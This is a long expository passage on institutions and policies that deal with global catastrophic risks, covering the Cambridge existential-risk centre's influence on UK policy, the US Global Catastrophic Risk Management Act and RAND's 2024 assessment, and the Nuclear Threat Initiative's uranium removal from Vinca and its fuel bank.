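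He stayed for less than five years. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear security and also holds a tenured post in Helsinki, joined as director in 2025. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* introduced her as the new director and announced a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons. The course is for ordinary citizens, who Amadae thinks should understand these weapons and demand more openness about them. This approach is close to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' original theory of change and quite far from the centre's earlier work with ministers and peers.

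### Asking experts when there are no data

Nobody has statistics on how often an engineered virus kills a tenth of humanity, so anyone who wants an estimate has to ask people who know the relevant science. Ordinary meetings are a poor way to do this. The first number that someone mentions pulls the others towards it, and junior people defer to senior ones. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures that reduce these effects. A common version has five steps:

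1. The organisers write a question with only one possible meaning, including a date, and recruit experts from different backgrounds.
2. Each expert looks at the evidence alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
3. The organisers show everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
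5. The organisers combine the second set by a rule that they chose in advance, such as taking the average.

Suppose that five experts first put the chance of some event at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 40 per cent, an average of 11 per cent. During the discussion they discover that the fifth expert had counted a much wider class of accidents than the others. She lowers her estimate to 10 per cent, and the average falls to 5 per cent. The procedure has removed a misunderstanding, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the five had or correct an error they all share.

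Researchers can use the same steps to choose topics. In 2017 a team from the centre asked roughly 30 European and American specialists which developments in biological engineering deserved attention, and they settled on 20.

*Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for the 2021 research assessment, credits this method with producing the centre's best-known work on AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to attack computers, people and political debate. It grew out of a workshop that the Cambridge centre and the Oxford institute organised together, and its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame, among others. The report sets out threats, scenarios and recommendations but no pooled estimates,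 so it looks more like the result of a well-organised consultation than of the five steps above.

One recommendation was that AI researchers should consider misuse before they publish, and sometimes withhold results. OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019, and the university counts this as an effect of the report. But Jack Clark of OpenAI helped write the report, so it is hard to know whether it influenced OpenAI or described what the company already wanted to do. The university's evidence is a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition that later worked with the centre on publication norms.

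### How bad a case to study

In 2022 Luke Kemp, a researcher at the centre, and several colleagues published *Climate Endgame* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Climate Endgame* argued that scientists had studied the worst outcomes of climate change far too little, given how much harm they could do, though it didn't predict human extinction. It proposed research on whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill huge numbers of people, and how famine, war and financial crises might trigger one another. The results would be used in an "integrated catastrophe assessment" covering climate change together with other global dangers.

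Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that the literature already had the opposite bias. Many studies of climate damage use scenarios in which emissions grow much faster than now seems plausible, and readers mistake these scenarios for forecasts. Burgess and his colleagues warned that overstating catastrophe also causes harm, such as despair and rash policies.

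Both complaints can be true, since thousands of studies may assume an implausible amount of coal while very few ask what would happen to food supplies and governments if the climate turned out to be more sensitive than expected. The reply is an argument against carrying out Kemp's programme by starting from the hottest scenario available and describing the consequences without saying how likely that scenario is. British officials face a similar choice when they decide how severe a disaster the country should plan for.

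### From a parliamentary group to *Future Proof*

The centre's involvement in British politics began with a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student affiliated with the centre, and her co-authors looked for ways to represent people who cannot vote because they haven't been born. They recommended an all-party parliamentary group, an informal club of MPs and peers interested in a subject. Such groups can hold meetings and publish reports but have no formal powers.

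Researchers from the centre then set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations with interested MPs and peers, and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group held five events on technological risks and opened an inquiry into long-term policymaking in late 2019. Lord Bird, who founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, became co-chair that year and campaigned for a bill to protect future generations. The centre's researchers advised on the draft, and Bird told the university that neither the campaign nor the draft would have existed without them. The bill did not become law.

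Some of the same people later made more specific proposals. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, especially from AI and biology. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, and its director, Sophie Dannreuther, had both worked in government and were research affiliates at the Cambridge centre. Tildy Stokes, a co-founder of the parliamentary group, consulted for the think tank, as she and Belfield disclose in an article on research spending.

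In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) recommended what the government should do over the following 12 months. They concentrated on biology and AI because they thought officials already paid more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons. Specialists from the Oxford and Cambridge centres wrote much of the detail.

Their main complaint was that nobody in government was answerable for extreme risks. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Pandemic planning assumed influenza and included no plan for a lockdown. To fix this, Ord and colleagues borrowed a system from industry with three "lines of defence":

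- Units of two to six civil servants inside departments would manage particular risks, such as a collapse of the electricity grid.
- A Chief Risk Officer would assign each risk to a minister, check the department's plans and hold the minister to account.
- An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, paid for by an endowment and accountable to Parliament, would audit the whole system and look for dangers that no department owned.

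Ord and colleagues also proposed a £3 million prize for software that identifies unknown germs from the genetic material in a patient's sample. They argued that doctors with such a tool could have recognised the first COVID-19 cases as a new disease similar to SARS. Other proposals were to screen orders for synthetic DNA, track progress in AI and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

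Most of these proposals were cheap. The yearly costs given in *Future Proof* add up to £53.4 million, of which £35 million would buy computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research. Ord and colleagues put the cost of COVID-19 to Britain at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. On those figures, the proposals would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of another such disaster by about one in 5,600. This calculation leaves out the proposals without a price, including more money for research, and assumes that new units and committees would improve preparation.

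The timing makes it hard to credit *Future Proof* with what came next. When it appeared in June 2021, the government had already committed to an AI strategy, a national resilience strategy and a biosecurity review, as Mercer himself pointed out in an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute. A review of how officials assess national risks was also under way. *Future Proof* could still influence the content of these documents, but not the decision to write them.

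### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords had appointed a committee on risk planning in October 2020, eight months before *Future Proof*. It received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses, according to a summary by CSIC, a Cambridge centre for infrastructure research. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, was a submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on how to define and classify extreme risks. The centre also had a more direct connection to the committee, whose members included Rees and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who was a visiting researcher at the centre.

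The committee published its findings in December 2021. It concluded that the pandemic had exposed the system as "deficient and too inflexible" (UK Parliament, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*), and it criticised officials for assessing risks centrally and in secret. The peers doubted that anyone could forecast individual disasters well enough, so their main remedy, unlike that of *Future Proof*, was to make the country better at coping with shocks in general (PreventionWeb, *Preparing for extreme risks*).

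A general approach is useful against dangers that no one has thought of. Emergency food and trained volunteers help in a flood, a blackout or an epidemic. But they do much less to stop someone from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus, and *Future Proof* gave more weight to that sort of prevention. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of its plans in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (February 2022).

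The government replied to the Lords in March 2022 with the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers accepted "the spirit" of the committee's report, a phrase that left them free to choose among its recommendations. The promised strategy was late. That summer the Institute for Government, a think tank with no stake in *Future Proof*, found that central coordination was weak and that departments struggled to find time for risks amid their daily work. The three lines of defence were supposed to solve both problems.

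The government finally published its Resilience Framework in December 2022, and the Lords debated their own report the next month (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, described the report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, recalled the estimate of 100 deaths and said that some 211,000 people had since died. Another speaker asked when the government would appoint its promised head of resilience and open a training academy.

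### What the government did with the proposals

By 2026 the government had acted on several of the problems that *Future Proof* identified, usually in its own way.

| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Estimated yearly cost | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Assess unlikely but extreme risks properly | Part of £8.3 million | Revised its method by 2023, but still leaves the least likely extremes out of its scenarios |
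| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer over all departments | Part of £8.3 million | Announced a head of resilience in 2022 and merged two Cabinet Office teams in 2025; departments still lead on their own risks |
| Found an independent National Extreme Risks Institute | Part of £8.3 million | Set up expert panels with independent chairs, but no institute |
| Make one body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million | Published a strategy covering the full range in 2023 and included biological security in the merged team's work |
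| Screen all orders for synthetic DNA | None given | Issued voluntary guidance in 2024 |
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | Founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, with a far larger budget |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | None given | Promised in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, without ruling out AI |

The merged team is the COBR Directorate, which handles both long-term resilience and immediate crises. It looks a little like the Chief Risk Officer's department, but the Cabinet Office's progress report on the plan, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), still describes a system in which each department leads on the risks in its own subject area. Ord and colleagues had wanted someone outside the department who could tell its minister that the plans were inadequate. The progress report mentions five new Chief Resilience Officers, but they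 work in local emergency partnerships and have no authority over ministers. In the United States, by contrast, Congress has passed a law requiring an assessment of catastrophic risks.

The government went furthest beyond the proposals on AI. Jade Leung, who contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute. Her appointment shows that the government wanted people from this field, but the chapter may not have led to the institute, because by 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a concern for governments everywhere.

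The 2023 edition of the National Risk Register was the first since 2008 to follow the structure of the classified assessment, and officials declassified more information than before, according to the Cabinet Office (2023). This answered the Lords' complaint about secrecy. Since 2025 the register has drawn on assessments that officials update more often.

The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks. It gives a pandemic caused by an unknown germ a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years and assumes that up to half the population could develop symptoms, a very different scenario from one with 100 deaths.

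British risk policy still handles the worst risks awkwardly. Planners work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of an event after removing "highly unlikely extremes". Officials then score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The lowest likelihood score covers anything with less than a 0.2 per cent chance of happening over five years, or about one in 2,500 per year. The highest impact score, "catastrophic", has no upper limit, so a disaster that would kill thousands can get the same impact score as one that would kill everyone.

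A national government has some excuse for leaving out extinction risks. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, but only about 70 in Britain, which makes this another example of the public-good problem. Officials who plan only for British residents can reasonably spend their time on floods and power cuts, though someone who counts everyone will think they have left out the most important cases.

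Officials treat AI separately as a "chronic" risk, a category for slow pressures such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics. They also have to consider how AI could make sudden events worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The chronic category suits job losses and disinformation better than one of the dangers *Future Proof* described, a human-level AI that does not share human values.

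### Cambridge's claim of influence

In its 2021 case study, the university says the centre's research and lobbying led governments and AI companies around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and to introduce measures against it. British universities receive public research money partly on the basis of such case studies, so they have an incentive to present their influence favourably.

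Six of the 12 items of evidence that the university lists are testimonials. Some of the witnesses were close to the centre. One ran the parliamentary group that the centre had created, and another was Browne, who wrote as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Two other items are the centre's own reports and a copy of its advice to the European Commission, which show that it offered advice but not that anybody took it.

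The least convincing example concerns the Vatican. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who chaired the centre, co-organised a workshop there in May 2014 and urged Pope Francis to talk about the environment. The Pope's letter on climate change appeared a year later, and the university traces part of it to the workshop. Dasgupta may well have had some effect, but it is difficult to see what the centre contributed that he would not have done anyway. He had been at Cambridge since 1992, and apart from him and Price, every member of staff named in the case study joined the university in 2015 or later.

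The centre's best-supported claim to influence is its role in setting up the parliamentary group. Its affiliates proposed the group and its researchers helped to create and run it, so the group probably wouldn't have existed without them. The group's effect on ministers is much less clear.

The case study was finished too early to cover *Future Proof* or the Lords report, but its broader claim can be tested against later government documents, which credit other sources. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report attributes improvements in crisis response to the recommendations of the public inquiry into COVID-19, and the wider approach to pandemics to lessons from the disease itself. The government did not adopt two central proposals of *Future Proof*, the independent institute and the powerful Chief Risk Officer. Even if it had, the credit would be hard to assign, because the Lords committee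 also called for a Government Chief Risk Officer in 2021 and the COVID-19 inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness in 2024.

Rees's seat on the Lords committee is a more plausible source of influence, since a minister publicly traced the committee's report back to him. But as a peer and former president of the Royal Society, he could have pressed for such an inquiry without a research centre. The centre could add people who had already worked out definitions and proposals when politicians became interested. Several of them moved between Cambridge, the think tank and Parliament. They may have improved the discussion in ways that official documents would not record, but there is no good evidence yet that this left Britain better prepared for an extreme risk.

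## A US law that requires catastrophic risks to be assessed

US law now requires part of what *Future Proof* recommended to British ministers as policy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risks that could wreck or end civilisation and to plan, with no deadline, for keeping Americans alive if one of these disasters happens. RAND, a large American research organisation, published an assessment in 2024.

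### What Congress ordered

The U.S. Code, the official collection of federal laws, now defines both kinds of risk. A global catastrophic risk is one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. An existential risk is only the possibility of human extinction, so the permanent dictatorship that worried Bostrom counts only as a global catastrophic risk.

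The law assigns these duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster response agency.

| Duty | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to four committees of Congress on catastrophic and existential risk | Secretary | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add a survival strategy to the federal emergency plans | Secretary | None |
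| Hold a national exercise to test the strategy | Head of FEMA | One year after the strategy joins the plans |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary | One year after the exercise |

Congress wanted expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It wanted the same for each of the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". The report also had to list very unlikely threats, forecast whether the risk would rise or fall over ten years, and explain what prevented a better assessment. More than a dozen departments and agencies, including NASA and the Treasury, were supposed to contribute.

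The survival strategy belongs in an annex to the plans that tell federal agencies how to work together. One of these plans, FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, applies after any incident that needs several agencies. The annex must explain how people will get food, water, shelter, basic communications, health care and public safety. Its planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces are too busy fighting to help much. Most disaster plans rely on help from undamaged areas, which these assumptions largely rule out.

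According to the U.S. Code, the deadlines for the exercise and the second report run from the date the annex is added, so neither falls due if the Secretary never finishes the annex. The Act gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it provides no funding.

Earlier versions of the law were stricter. Senators John Cornyn and Alex Padilla proposed nearly the same survival strategy in a separate bill, the *Keeping Everyone Safe and Securing Lives by Emergency Readiness Act* (2022), which gave the President one year to produce it. The main bill also lost several provisions before it became law. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), described a version that put the President in charge, supported by a committee of senior officials, and required him to report on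 whether the government could keep functioning in each kind of catastrophe. It also required unclassified reports and a public strategy, while the final text allows officials to meet their duties with documents that only Congress sees.

There is no public estimate of what agencies would spend to carry out the Senate version, because the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, did not produce one.

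### Who pressed for it

Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. They were the two most senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee, which approved it by voice vote less than six weeks later. Mark Green of Tennessee offered similar text in the House as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (House Rules Committee, 2022), and the Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October contains a Senate amendment that would add the Act to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence authorisation every year and rarely finds time for a separate vote on an obscure subject, so using the defence bill probably mattered more than any argument about extinction.

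Several outside groups supported the bill, but the public record doesn't show that any of them changed the outcome. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*, a page of lobbying disclosures, links that group to both the Senate and House bills. One of its lobbyists, Andy Keiser, had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a former congressman from Michigan. Another, Natalie Enclade, had directed FEMA's work on individual and community preparedness and had been seconded to the homeland security committee. The page lists no sums and doesn't describe what the lobbyists did.

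Rogers also supported the bill in public. He and Brad Carson, another former congressman, presented it as a defence measure and urged Congress to pass it soon in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, an article for the news site Breaking Defense (Carson and Rogers, 2022). They described both the risk assessment and the review of plans for keeping the government running as critical, but Congress dropped the review when it passed the assessment.

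The Federation of American Scientists, which has worked to persuade officials since 1945, backed the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, mainly on grounds of cost. It compared the $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought it would take to help prevent the next pandemic.

The clearest trace of any organisation from this field is a footnote in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' explanation of why the country needed the law. It cites a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, from which the committee took its list of current risks. The foundation's research therefore reached the people who wrote the explanation, though they may have looked for a source after deciding to support the bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* covers one of that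 institute's lobbying contracts and names eight bills, but not this one. The institute may have worked on the Act in other ways.

It is unknown how much difference all this support made. The bill might well have passed without any lobbying, since COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans by the end of 2022 and the two senators with the most say over homeland security wanted it passed.

### RAND's assessment

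The department's science directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department, for an assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) summarises what is known about six dangers: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets. The Act gives the same examples, except that it lists emerging technologies in general rather than AI. Neither list includes solar flares, which Peters had mentioned when he introduced the bill.

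Their main conclusion is that global catastrophic risk has been rising in recent years and will probably keep rising over the coming decade. The risks from supervolcanoes and impacts from space should not grow, so the increase comes from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, all of which depend at least partly on what people do. This fits the Oxford researchers' argument from the fossil record.

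RAND does not class climate change as an existential risk. Roger Pielke Jr., one of the critics of *Climate Endgame*, welcomed this in a commentary for AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank. He reads the assessment as showing that climate risks are local and regional rather than global. But the Act counts only extinction as existential, and climate change can do enormous damage, or make a war or famine more likely, without causing extinction.

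RAND's main conclusion gives the direction in which risk is changing but no probability. The Act required more than that, though a single total for all the risks would be hard to defend because the kinds of evidence available differ greatly from one risk to another.

Supervolcanoes have a geological record. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest class of eruption happens about once every 17,000 years. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years is then roughly

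30 / 17,000 ≈ 0.0018

or 0.18 per cent. Their range of uncertainty, from 5,200 to 48,000 years between eruptions, turns this into anything from 0.06 to 0.6 per cent. That is a wide range but a usable one. (It is also only the chance of the eruption, not of a catastrophe that sets back civilisation.)

Nuclear war has no such record. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since then. Suppose that the true risk were 3.8 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 77 years would be 0.962⁷⁷, or about 5 per cent, so a yearly risk that high would be surprising but not out of the question. Over the next 30 years it would add up to

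1 − 0.962³⁰ ≈ 0.69

The peaceful record is therefore consistent with a 30-year risk from almost nothing to more than two in three. Analysts can narrow this range by studying crises and false alarms, but they have to use judgement. The risk from superintelligent AI is even harder to estimate because there are no past cases.

The total of these figures mostly reflects a guess about the least understood danger, so better measurements of volcanoes would hardly change it. Congress allowed for this difficulty with individual threats by requiring only figures that are feasible and credible, but it attached no such condition to the total. A ranking of the dangers, with the reasons for each judgement, would probably be more useful to a planner than one number.

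### What has happened to the Act since

The assessment is the clearest public result so far. The law was still in force in May 2026, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* from that month. The next required report to Congress is not due until the end of 2033, when RAND's chapter on AI will be about nine years old.

Much of the remaining work belongs to FEMA, whose future became uncertain soon after RAND finished. In January 2025 President Donald Trump created a council to review the agency and talked of getting rid of it. That May, the administration dismissed FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, a day after he told Congress that abolishing the agency would not be in the public interest. His successor, David Richardson, resigned in November.

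Trump's policy also conflicts with the assumptions in the Act. In an executive order of March 2025, he called for state and local governments to take a larger role in preparing for disasters. That may work for a flood, but the survival strategy is for a case where those governments have largely stopped functioning, leaving only a national plan. The administration also closed the US Agency for International Development in 2025, although the Act lists its head among the officials who should help with the assessment.

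Work on the annex may have continued, since officials could have written it and kept it confidential. But the staff who would have to carry out the strategy have had more immediate worries.

### Measures that also help in ordinary years

Official interest in rare disasters comes and goes, so a measure is likely to last longer if it is useful in the meantime. Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with the risk analyst Tony Barrett in 2011, has made this a principle. The institute is a small think tank without a campus, and its researchers have written about AI, nuclear war, asteroids and how to compare such risks.

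Baum argued in a 2015 paper in the journal *Futures* that people seldom need to care about the distant future to support preventing catastrophes. Longtermists appeal to the distant future, but most people don't care very much about it. Many catastrophes could happen within the lifetimes of people now living, who have good reason to want protection. Many protective measures also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe, so advocates can build them into things that people already do. For example, someone who cycles to work to save money and get fit also cuts emissions.

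The campaign for the Act took much the same approach as Baum, though its backers may not have read him. In the press release *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs), Peters talked about national security and getting help to people in Michigan. A plan for feeding people when the power is out would also be useful after a large hurricane.

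A government that follows this advice may neglect dangers when reducing them brings no side benefits. In a hypothetical example, two measures cost $100 million each. Better ventilation in public buildings cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million and also saves $150 million in sick days. A sealed refuge cuts the risk by ten in a million but has no other benefit. A government that counts only the everyday savings will choose the ventilation over the refuge, even though the refuge reduces the risk of extinction ten times as much. Limits on AI development could be even harder to justify this way, because they may impose immediate costs on companies and customers.

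Baum accepts that some measures make sense only to people who value the far future, but he thinks these measures are a minority and that most of the total risk can be reduced without them. Whether popular measures do harm depends on what they replace. If nobody would have paid for the refuge, the ventilation is a pure gain. If politicians will deal with catastrophic risk only once a decade and then consider it settled, adopting the easy measure may leave no chance to adopt a harder one.

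His point about people now living also weakens the objection. The United States has about 340 million inhabitants, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 340 American lives on average. US agencies commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million when judging safety rules, which would make the reduction worth at least $3.4 billion. By that standard, even the refuge is a bargain, without counting side benefits or future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley develop this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Its weak part is the one-in-a-million figure, because someone has to estimate it and convince a finance ministry that it is right.

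### Global Shield and the case for covering every hazard

Global Shield is an advocacy organisation that lobbies governments on all global catastrophic risks together. It began work after the Act had passed. Its co-founder Rumtin Sepasspour and Courtney Tee described its outlook in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They argued that governments should not manage global threats separately, because the threats are connected, and praised the "slow, and at times boring work of risk governance".

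Emergency managers call this an all-hazards approach. They start from the consequences of a disaster rather than its cause, because different events can cut off the same services. A solar storm, a cyberattack and a nuclear explosion can each leave a region without electricity, and its hospitals then need fuel for their generators. A single plan costs less than three and may also help with a danger that nobody foresaw, as might the general resilience that the House of Lords committee wanted. The Act's survival strategy takes this approach, as do the British risk registers when they try to put floods and pandemics on one scale.

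There is also a political argument for having one office cover every hazard. After an epidemic, governments spend money on epidemics for a few years and then lose interest. An office that covers every hazard can keep its staff and budget when attention moves from one danger to another. It can also compare dangers, which a department responsible for only one has little reason to do.

Critics can reply that the consequences differ more than the approach assumes. In a long winter blackout, officials bring people together in heated halls, which would be one of the worst responses to a severe pandemic. Researchers who plan food supplies for nuclear war point out that it could reduce harvests for years. A stockpile for a hurricane lasts days or weeks. Prevention has even less in common across hazards, since an asteroid survey does nothing about a dangerous virus.

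In March 2025, Trump sided with the critics on critical infrastructure policy. He ordered officials to review it and move from an "all-hazards approach" to a "risk-informed" one, which gives priority to the most serious risks. An office can combine the two by assessing every hazard first and then spending most of its money on the worst.

How far to concentrate on particular hazards depends on how unevenly the risk is spread among them. A general measure might cut the risk from every hazard by 10 per cent, while a specific measure with the same cost halves the risk from just one. If six hazards contribute equally, the specific measure removes half of one sixth, or about 8 per cent of the total, slightly less than the general measure. But in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. On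 those figures AI accounts for 60 per cent of the total, so halving its risk would remove 30 per cent, three times as much as the general measure.

Few general measures would cut the risk from AI by as much as 10 per cent. Stored food and backup generators help people recover once a disaster is over, but a hostile superintelligence might not let them. The all-hazards approach is therefore a poor way to prepare for an AI catastrophe, which Ord considers the most likely kind, although it is a good way to prepare for most others.

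## The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which builds what it recommends

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit in Washington that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, set it up in 2001. Like most organisations in this field, it publishes research and tries to persuade governments, but it has also paid for protective measures and helped carry them out. It helped remove bomb-grade uranium from a poorly guarded laboratory, raised money for an international reserve of reactor fuel, and developed software that checks orders for synthetic DNA.

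At the end of the Cold War, Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar had already championed a programme that used American money to secure Soviet nuclear weapons and materials. A private group could add little by duplicating a government effort of that size. NTI says it generally doesn't take on work that is inherently the government's responsibility. Its best-known projects fill gaps where officials wanted something done but could not pay for it or agree on it.

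### Uranium from a reactor near Belgrade

The Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences is a research centre outside Belgrade. The Soviet Union helped Yugoslavia build the institute's main reactor in 1959. From 1976 the reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, 80 per cent of which was the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The institute shut the reactor down in 1984 but kept the fuel, including 5,046 small pieces it had never used.

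According to *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003), a study based partly on interviews with officials, each piece contained 10.9 grams of uranium oxide. Together the pieces held 55 kilograms of oxide, or about 48 kilograms of uranium. The US government announced that this was enough for two and a half bombs. Bleek points out that this figure assumes a sophisticated design, and that the stock was barely enough for one bomb of the simpler type that terrorists would probably attempt.

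American officials wanted the unused fuel out of the country. The Yugoslavs were also worried about 2.4 tonnes of used fuel, which was radioactive and poorly stored. Their scientists had turned up uninvited at a meeting near Hamburg in 1995 to describe the problem, and an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later called what they said "a horror story". Yugoslavia refused to give up the unused fuel unless somebody paid to deal with the used fuel.

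The US government had no legal authority to pay for that, so it asked NTI. In August 2002, NTI (2002) announced that it had committed up to $5 million for the IAEA to prepare the storage pool for draining and help dismantle the reactor. Holgate, an NTI official, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the group had decided in five days and that this was its biggest single grant.

Once the deal was in place, the removal was quick. Technicians loaded the unused fuel onto a lorry and waited under guard for about 12 hours. They were not allowed to contact their families in case the plan leaked. Early on 22 August a convoy took the fuel to the airport, and a plane flew it to Dimitrovgrad in Russia, where a nuclear institute was to dilute it until it was useless for weapons.

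Sources disagree about who paid for what. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the removal cost $3 million and that NTI would cover most of it. But the State Department said it had contributed about $2 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*, and NTI said its own money was for the used fuel and the reactor. It is more likely that the US government paid for much of the removal and NTI paid to meet the condition that Yugoslavia had attached to it.

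Nunn said he believed the project would not have gone forward without NTI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Richard Armitage, then the US deputy secretary of state, told the group that its efforts were "critical to and a major factor in" closing the deal. Although the quotation comes from NTI's own press release, it is unusually good evidence by the standards of this field, because Armitage was crediting an outside group with something his own government had been unable to do. Bleek's account also fits, since he found that friction between and within US agencies had hampered the operation. He concluded that anyone in charge of such removals needs the freedom to negotiate compensation case by case.

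Without NTI, Congress might eventually have changed the law, or another donor might have come forward, so the grant may only have brought the removal forward by some years. Even so, if thieves had a 1 per cent chance of getting the fuel in any year, removing it five years earlier would avoid about a 5 per cent risk of theft (1 − 0.99⁵).

The used fuel stayed at Vinca for longer. It contained about 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 6 kilograms of plutonium, though a thief would have found it much harder to move. The trade site NS Energy reported that a later contract to send it to Russia cost $25 million, of which Serbia paid $11 million and the United States $7 million. NTI paid $0.1 million. By then the American government could evidently help pay for work on used fuel, so charity money was much less needed.

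Vinca's larger effect may have been as an example. A State Department official told Nuclear Engineering International that it set a precedent for removing uranium from 24 similar reactors in 16 countries. Russia and the United States later took back fuel from other research reactors, though they might have done so without Vinca.

A terrorist bomb made from this uranium could have killed a great many people in one city, but by itself it would have been far short of a global catastrophe. Removing the fuel reduces global catastrophic risk mainly if such an attack could start a wider nuclear war, whose smoke might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. NTI needs that argument less than an institute concerned only with extinction would, because preventing the destruction of a city is reason enough for the project.

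### A reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. But a plant that makes it can also make highly enriched uranium, and enriching uranium for a power station takes more than half of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon. A country that builds an enrichment plant for its power stations therefore gets much of what it would need for a bomb, and other governments cannot be sure whether it wants fuel or a weapon.

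Governments can plausibly justify building a uranium enrichment plant by saying that foreign suppliers might cut them off in a political dispute. The fuel bank is meant to answer that concern by holding low-enriched uranium that the IAEA can sell to a member state unable to buy fuel elsewhere. Supporters quoted by BuzzFeed News in *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals* said this removes a pretext for enrichment, and one quoted by The Astana Times, a newspaper in Kazakhstan, gave Iran as the example of what the bank should help to avoid.

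NTI built on a proposal by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who suggested in *The Economist* in 2003 that countries share facilities for making fuel. NTI added money and a specific plan. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, Nunn telephoned the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI, in 2005 and asked him to back a bank that would cost an estimated $150 million. Buffett agreed, and in September 2006 NTI pledged $50 million of his money on the condition that governments provide another $100 million and the IAEA approve the bank.

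The European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States provided the matching funds. Kuwait's $10 million took the total past $100 million in 2009, and the IAEA's governing board approved the bank in 2010. The IAEA then needed a site and a legal agreement with the host country. NTI reported that when the IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the agreement, Nunn delivered a message from Buffett, who called himself a patient investor but asked Nunn to tell the decision-makers "that I am 84 years old!"

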